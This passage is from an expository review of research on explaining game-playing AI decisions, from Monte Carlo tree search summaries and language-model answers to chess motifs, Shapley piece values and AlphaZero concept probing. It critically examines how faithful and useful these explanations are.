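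The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because each type of explanation appeared with only one board position, so a high rating may partly reflect an easy position. The fake explanation got a higher rating than four of the genuine types. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look complete and distracted people from checking the reasons against the board.

Like Sudoku, SameGame has no opponent, so the program's sequence of moves alone proves that the predicted score can be reached, though not that it is the highest possible.

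A larger study, *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024), explained why a search assigned a passenger to one shared minibus instead of another. Its tool turns a question into a logical condition, such as the passenger arriving on time in every future in the tree, and reports in writing how often and by how much those futures violate it. The 82 participants rated these written reports above both a map and a drawing of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. They found the drawing harder to understand than the map, and seeing more examples of it didn't help much.

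These results suggest that people prefer a summary to the tree itself. But neither study tested whether participants could predict the program's next choice or recognise a bad one.

### Using extra records from the search

Plain MCTS records little besides visits and average results. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses the additional records kept by methods that programmers add to strengthen the search. One method stores a move's average result across all positions. Another does the same for pairs of consecutive moves, which shows whether a move is a good reply to the previous one. A third passes exact results up the tree, so the program can mark a move as a proven win or loss. None of these methods requires knowledge of a particular game, so the researchers could build their tool into Ludii, a system with more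 than 1,400 games.

In one Breakthrough position, the program's chosen move won 87 per cent of its simulations. Across all positions, the same move won 64 per cent, while an alternative won 75 per cent. But as a reply to the opponent's last move, it won 86 per cent and the alternative won 74 per cent. The user can see from these extra records that the move is strong because of what the opponent has just played.

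An example from Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, is less reassuring. The program chose a move with an estimated 55 per cent chance of winning. According to the generated explanation, 89 of the 221 available moves were "highly likely" wins, and one had an estimated 100 per cent chance, 45 percentage points higher than the chosen move. It would be strange for the program to choose a move with a roughly even chance if it really had 89 that were highly likely to win.

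This is probably because the program had hardly tried most of those moves. The search ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, which leaves an average of 16 for each of the others and probably far fewer for many. A move that the program has tried once and won has a perfect record. The explanation instead attributes the choice to a further statistic, which rated the apparently perfect move about 3 per cent lower than the chosen one. That statistic did influence the search, but a user also needs to know how little evidence the 100 per cent is based on. Without that information, the label "highly likely" is misleading even if every number in the explanation is accurate.

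Kowalski and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and didn't test it with users. They found the template sentences repetitive and too technical, and plan to have a language model rewrite them.

### Letting a language model answer

Other researchers use language models to interpret the question as well as to write the answer. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, defined 26 types of question about a particular decision. A language model chooses the type and writes the matching logical expression, ordinary software checks this against the tree, and a language model puts the result into words. In a test with 620 questions, the best version scored 72 per cent on an automatic measure of factual consistency on the first attempt, while GPT-4o without the framework scored 42 per cent.

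The researchers have to rewrite the question types, variables and formulas for each new task. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) tried to do without them in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*. In their system, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) identifies what the user is asking about. A separate step checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence, and if it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the relevant position. The language model then writes an answer from the statistics.

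They tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into a hole. Out of 21 questions, the language model correctly identified the question type in 18, the position in 20 and the action in 15. The check for sufficient evidence was right all 21 times, but it relied on hand-written rules and human involvement, so this result doesn't show whether the language model can detect missing evidence.

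The researchers checked only whether the final answers contained the necessary evidence, and 15 of the 21 answers passed every check. Such a check can miss contradictions. In a sample answer explaining why the agent moved left, the risk of moving down is given as 34.1 per cent in one paragraph and 78.4 per cent in the next. The risk of moving left is 58.4 per cent, so if the lower figure were right, moving down would be safer and the answer's reason for rejecting it would be false.

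The higher figure is more plausible. If the researchers used the standard 4 × 4 map, the agent stood between two holes and would slide into one of them two times out of three when it tried to move down. The answer also leaves out the option of moving up. Lu and colleagues mention this omission but not the contradiction. A template would have copied the same number both times, so the more flexible system adds another way for an explanation to be unfaithful.

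### A losing reply hidden by an average

Even when an explanation copies every statistic correctly, it may leave out the one branch that matters. Suppose White's program recommends move A after these simulations:

| Black's reply to A | Simulations | White wins | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary replies | 990 (110 each) | 594 (60%) | White wins |
| A sacrifice | 10 | 8 (80%) | Black wins |
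| Total | 1,000 | 602 (60.2%) | Black wins |

Another move, B, won 104 of 200 simulations, or 52 per cent, so the program rates A higher. But Black can force a win after the sacrifice by playing every later move accurately. The simulations seldom included those moves, so the sacrifice looked like a blunder and the search spent little time on it.

Both of Baier and Kaisers's operations then hide the sacrifice. Tree simplification shows the most-sampled replies, and the sacrifice has the fewest samples. Subtree summarisation gives it a weight of 1 per cent. Listing the reply that is worst for White wouldn't reveal the sacrifice either, because the program's statistics show it as the best reply for White.

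Now suppose the program discovered the forced win just before its time ran out, and White lost all ten simulations. The average for A would fall only to 59.4 per cent, still well above B. With more time, the search would try the sacrifice more often, and after another 143 losses A would drop below B. If the search stops before then, the tree contains the losing line but A's high average obscures it, so in this case listing the worst reply would help.

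Kowalski and colleagues published a Connect Four example in which one move had an average equivalent to a 60 per cent chance of winning after five simulations, although the program had already proved that the move loses. The average still included simulations in which the opponent failed to play the winning reply. Because the program also passed exact results up the tree, the move could count as a loss in the explanation.

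In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) showed that such positions are common in chess. They searched 200 grandmaster games for "traps", moves after which the opponent can force a quick win. After 47 plies, about 12 per cent of the positions contained a trap in which the forced win takes at most five plies.

They then ran UCT, the standard form of MCTS, on positions with traps. UCT scores moves from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In a position with a five-ply trap, it scored the losing move −0.066 and the move it rated highest −0.056. These scores equal winning chances of 46.7 and 47.2 per cent, and no user could tell from them that one of the moves loses by force.

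Minimax finds traps like this because a single winning reply determines the score, however many other replies fail. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations* (Baier and Winands, 2018) attributes the weakness of MCTS partly to averaging and partly to highly selective search, and combines it with minimax to correct this. *M2-PALE* (Qian, Zhao and Miller, 2026) applies language models and process mining, which looks for patterns in records of events, to explaining such hybrids.

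Ramanujan and colleagues tested a plain UCT program, and their results don't describe modern engines. Leela also uses MCTS, but it has beaten Stockfish, which it couldn't have done if it often fell into five-ply traps. Still, when an MCTS program misses a reply, a summary of its simulations will repeat the mistake.

### What more questions can repair

If a user doubts the sacrifice, "explore" leads to the position after it and shows that only ten simulations support the favourable score. The user can then distrust the score even without knowing the refutation.

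Extra search does not reliably expose a losing move. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT from the position after the losing move, which forces extra search much as "think about" does. They let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needs to find the trap. UCT recognised the three-ply trap, but with the five-ply trap its score stayed above −0.15, or a winning chance of more than 42 per cent. Most of the search went into lines deeper than necessary. A user who asked the program to think again would have been falsely reassured, and the larger search would have made the wrong score look better supported.

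The command "expect response" is more promising, because the user can make Black play the sacrifice every time. In a five-ply trap, it is then White's turn, and any White move gives Black a forced win in three plies, a depth at which UCT did find the win. But the user has to name the right reply. A grandmaster might do so, but a beginner is unlikely to find it among, say, 35 legal replies. "Search together" doesn't solve this problem if the user gives advice about the most-visited positions, since the search has hardly visited the position after the sacrifice.

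The reason a new search finds for a move may be good but have played no part in the original decision. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a student who asks why a program suggests such a timid move when White could capture a queen. The capture loses, but the tree contains almost nothing about it because the program's chess knowledge steered the search elsewhere. An additional search can show the student how the capture fails. This answers the question about chess, but the program originally avoided the capture because of its prior knowledge, before it had calculated any of those lines. The additional search may also find that the student was right, and the program can then change its recommendation.

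None of the six commands explains that prior knowledge. If a neural network rates a position at 62 per cent, the user can explore the tree down to that position but will find only the number. The tools also report only the scenarios their designers chose to count. A standard Connect Four board has 69 lines of four, so a designer can include them all. Chess has no such complete list, and a summary that counts captures and checks could miss the reason for a quiet move even if the search had examined every important reply.

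## Explaining engine moves through chess ideas

Chess teachers explain moves through pieces, familiar patterns and plans. Researchers have tried to explain engine moves in the same terms, without showing readers the search tree or its statistics. In a survey of this work, Björnsson (2024) argued that the pursuit of playing strength had drawn effort away from programs that can explain their decisions in terms people understand. He thinks explanations may matter even more now, partly because engines may learn concepts that people don't have. The *ICGA Journal*, which published the survey, summarized his case as a call to make chess a standard test case for explainable AI, as the fruit fly is for genetics.

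### The position and the engine

An explanation in chess terms can be about the position or about the engine. Suppose a black bishop attacks White's undefended knight, and both Stockfish and the two-ply piece counter move the knight away. In both cases, the position explains the move, because Black was threatening to win the knight for nothing. Explanations of the engines would differ because the two programs calculate very differently.

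If a pawn guards the knight, capturing it may be a mistake. The position then gives no good reason for the capture, but we can still explain that the piece counter chose it because its search stops before the pawn recaptures.

These explanations also need different tests. A claim about the position should hold up in other lines of play, regardless of how the engine works. To test a claim about the engine, researchers have to change the part of the calculation it refers to and see whether the move changes, as they did when they tested networks for look-ahead.

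### What each piece contributes

Players sometimes analyse a position by imagining it without one of its pieces. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, turned this habit into a calculation. The engine evaluates the position with different sets of pieces removed, and the method credits each piece with its average effect on White's chance of winning. This average is a Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's result among its members:

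value of a piece = Σ w(S) × [f(S with the piece) − f(S)], where w(S) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

Here S is a set of other pieces, s is the number of pieces in it, and n is the number of pieces on the original board apart from the kings. The function f gives White's chance of winning when only those pieces and the two kings are on the board. The sum covers every possible S.

In Spinnato's example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. The engine rates the position as even. This is the calculation for the rook on e4:

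| Other pieces on the board | White's chance without the rook | With the rook | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 98.3% | +48.3 | 1/3 |
| White's other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | +1.7 | 1/6 |
| Black's queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | +26.0 | 1/6 |
| Both | 28.3% | 50.0% | +21.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 28 percentage points. The other rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56, so the values sum to zero and White stays at the 50 per cent it would have with only the kings on the board.

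Only the last row shows the effect of removing the rook from the actual position, a loss of 21.7 points rather than 28. Half the weight goes to boards without Black's queen, on which White wins easily with a single rook. Spinnato warns that the values are averages over many hypothetical boards and shouldn't be read as the effect of removing a piece from the real one.

Removing a piece also changes what the others can do. The rook on e4 stands between Black's queen and White's king, so removing it puts the king in check. The rook's value therefore reflects both the extra material and the blocked diagonal, and a reader can't separate the two. In another of Spinnato's positions, one of White's own pawns counts in Black's favour because it blocks checkmates that would be possible on some of the reduced boards. A player may find that instructive, but those mates may never be available in the game.

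Some of the reduced boards are illegal. In that case, Spinnato gives the turn to the other side, and if the engine still rejects the position, he counts it as a draw. Switching the turn means evaluating a different situation, since whose turn it is can decide a game. The method also can't value the kings, because an engine needs both on the board. In one example, White wins by moving the king out of a pin, but the only sign of this in the values is that White's queen is worth less than usual. The number of boards doubles with each extra piece, so the practical limit is about fourteen pieces besides the kings.

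The values depend on the engine. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish gave White a 91 per cent chance and Leela gave 67 per cent, and the two engines valued one of White's rooks and Black's queen quite differently. But the method uses only the engine's outputs, so it doesn't show how the engine arrived at them.

### Motifs that have to work on new positions

A piece's value doesn't tell a player what to do with the piece. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, instead explain why one move is better than another by naming motifs, such as a passed pawn or pressure on the king, that appear after the better move and not after the worse one. Their method, BinProp, first builds a collection of general motifs:

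1. A language model proposes a motif as a short program that answers yes or no for any position.
2. The motif runs on 100,000 positions that Stockfish rates as clearly good for the player to move and 100,000 that it rates as clearly bad. The difference between the two rates of "yes" is called Δ. For "the player to move is ahead in material", the rates are 61.5 and 5.5 per cent, so Δ is 56 points.
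3. The method keeps the motif if Δ is above 1 point and the motif doesn't largely repeat an earlier one. If it does, the method keeps whichever has the higher Δ.
4. The language model receives feedback, including examples of failures, and proposes another motif. This continues for 100 rounds.

Eight language models produced 192 chess motifs in this way. For each move to be explained, Stockfish plays out several lines after it and after a weaker alternative. BinProp then checks the motifs against four positions in which the better move has preserved the advantage and four that follow the weaker move. It ranks the motifs by Δ multiplied by how well they fit these eight positions, and selects up to three.

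A motif can fit eight positions by accident. Press and Golubev give the example "Black has a pawn on d6", which separates the good positions from the bad ones in one case but says little about why either side stands better. They therefore test each motif on 24 positions that played no part in its selection. Eight are good, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are "nearby negatives". A nearby negative follows a good line almost to the end, but then the player with the advantage makes a weaker move and loses it. These boards look much like the good ones, and the pawn is still on d6. The score is

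min(share of good positions with "yes", share of bad ones with "no", share of nearby negatives with "no")

A motif that is right about every good and bad position but only two of the eight nearby negatives scores 25 per cent.

Press and Golubev state that the score measures how well the ideas distinguish favourable from unfavourable positions, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". The language model is given positions and Stockfish's evaluations of them, but nothing from Stockfish's network. Because the score tests explanations of the position, a motif about king safety could score 100 per cent even if no part of the engine's calculation corresponded to king safety.

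### How well the motifs did

The comparison method gave each language model the same eight sample positions and asked it to write three motifs directly. These are the average scores over 100 positions from master games:

| Language model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
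| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

BinProp did better with every model, although the gain for DeepSeek could be due to chance. With direct prompting, the models tended to describe details of the sample boards. One of Fable 5's motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

The improvement is large, but the scores are still low. A function that answered each position at random would average about 35 per cent, higher than any result in the table. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the motifs, because positions in the same group are similar, so a real feature of the board often gives the wrong answer for many of them at once, while random errors are spread evenly. Even so, BinProp's best set of motifs was wrong, on average, for about 70 per cent of the positions in whichever group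 it handled worst.

BinProp also had far more information than direct prompting, because it could use 200,000 positions evaluated by Stockfish. Its main advantage seems to come from having general motifs and checking them against the sample positions. When Press and Golubev ranked the motifs by Δ and skipped this check, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8 to 1.6 per cent. Choosing at random among the motifs that passed the check worked about as well as using the ranking formula. In shorter runs, three of the four best models did better when they proposed motifs independently than when they received feedback.

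The method also works beyond chess. It raised the scores of all eight models in Go and shogi, and of seven in draughts.

The reader doesn't see the program that was scored. Many motifs, including 19 of Fable 5's 20, combine several ideas and can return "yes" for different reasons in different positions. BinProp finds the branch of the program that applied, fills in a template with facts from the board, and has a language model rewrite the result. For example, the text may describe White's bishop attacking two squares near Black's king. Software checks claims such as where the pieces stand, but the score is for the whole motif, so it doesn't show that the single idea in the text would work on new positions.

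Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 60 per cent of 232 answers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 49 to 71 per cent, so the result is compatible with no preference. On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp's 75 per cent of the time, but the interval was wider. The players judged which text better explained the advantage and didn't have to use either one to find a move.

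### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers who want to explain the engine have to examine its internals. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether AlphaZero's network, which learned without seeing any human games, contains the concepts that people use. They studied the network without its tree search.

For each concept, the researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the network's activations by weights and adds the results. For example, if a probe can calculate which side has safer pieces in new positions, that information is easy to read from the activations. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function and 116 others, such as whether a player has both bishops. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 more.

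A probe might also succeed because the concept is obvious from the board. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights to check this. These probes usually did much worse, so AlphaZero had evidently computed something closely related to the concepts. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, mostly in the first half of the network's layers.

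The match was incomplete, and it didn't always improve as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network during training and then harder again. In all twelve of the extreme cases in which the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could capture Black's queen. The formula scores the board with the queen still on it, while the network's evaluation seems to reflect the possible capture, so the probe's rating may be more accurate in these positions.

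The 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that probing measures correlation and can't establish causation. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used probes to study a top engine's network and compared the network's evaluations with those of the engine's hand-written function. Pálsson's thesis, which also covers a Sudoku solver, reports that probing results are only moderately correlated with how important a concept is. A list of concepts that probes can find therefore doesn't yet explain any particular move.

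### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probing finds only concepts that researchers have already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because those positions were likely to be difficult.

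AlphaZero's search provided a preferred line of play from each position and several inferior ones. The researchers then looked for a vector v, a list of weights that are mostly zero, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in an inferior line. If something increases along the preferred line and not along the others, v may represent it. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Other positions in which the same vector separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

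To find the vectors worth teaching, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the final version in new examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. They then dropped 27 per cent of the rest because human games represented them at least as well as AlphaZero's games did, which left less than 2 per cent of the original set.

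The surviving concepts have no names. In one example, most players would continue an attack on Black's king by capturing a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. The later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, but warns that such labels oversimplify.

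Four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to learn these concepts from examples. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

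| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle. If they had learned nothing and each had an even chance of doing better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one study out of sixteen.

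The study had no control group, so it can't show that the concepts caused the improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could vary. The grandmasters may also have picked up AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to delay an attack, which would help with puzzles on any concept. The researchers had checked for this with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen to teach a concept. A second group of grandmasters studying random positions would have provided the same check, but would be hard to recruit. Kramnik was a co-author of the probing study, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

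The 2023 abstract says that the grandmasters "show improvements", while the main text of the 2025 version says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement". The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One had chosen to develop a bishop to e3 at once but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called it clever to go to g5 first, because this provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position. That player found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards.

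This work gets closer to explaining the engine than the motifs do, because the vectors come from inside the network. There is also some causal evidence that such vectors affect play. When Schut and colleagues shifted AlphaZero's activations towards vectors for known strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes. They report this test only for themes that people had already labelled, not for the new concepts.

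### Predicting, playing better and catching mistakes

Of these, only the grandmaster study measured anything like predicting the engine's next move. The players tried to find the best move but were scored on agreement with AlphaZero, so the study resembles a forward-simulation test. After the lesson, four of the world's best players still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves on puzzles chosen to illustrate what they had just studied. Less experienced players would probably do worse.

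Motifs and piece values are harder to turn into predictions. The motifs describe positions 8 to 26 plies after the move, so a player who knows that White should aim for pressure on the king still has to work out which move leads there. A motif is simulatable, because anyone can count material or check for a pair of bishops, but this replaces only the evaluation at the end of a line, and the player still has to do the search. Piece values are no easier to use, because the engine has to recalculate them for each new position.

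None of the studies measured whether people win more games after reading the explanations. Agreeing more often with AlphaZero probably means playing better moves, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, but the grandmasters' gains are too uncertain to say how much better. Press and Golubev offer indirect evidence for motifs. They used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two lines was better, and the judgments from higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish's more often. This shows that the motifs contain useful chess knowledge, but a program applied them, not a person. Spinnato leaves tests with learners to future work.

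People are least likely to catch the engine's mistakes with these methods, because all of them rely on its judgement. The motifs depend on which positions Stockfish rates as good, the puzzles treat AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, and the piece values divide up the engine's score. Suppose the two-ply piece counter rated the positions for BinProp instead. Because it ignores recaptures, "no enemy bishop attacks my knight" could become a motif with a high score. The explanation would be clear and would still match the piece counter's judgements on new positions, but it would present the counter's mistake as a principle of chess.

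Comparing engines offers some protection against one engine's mistakes. When Stockfish and Leela disagree about a position, a player can use the piece values to see where to look, but still has to work out which engine is right.
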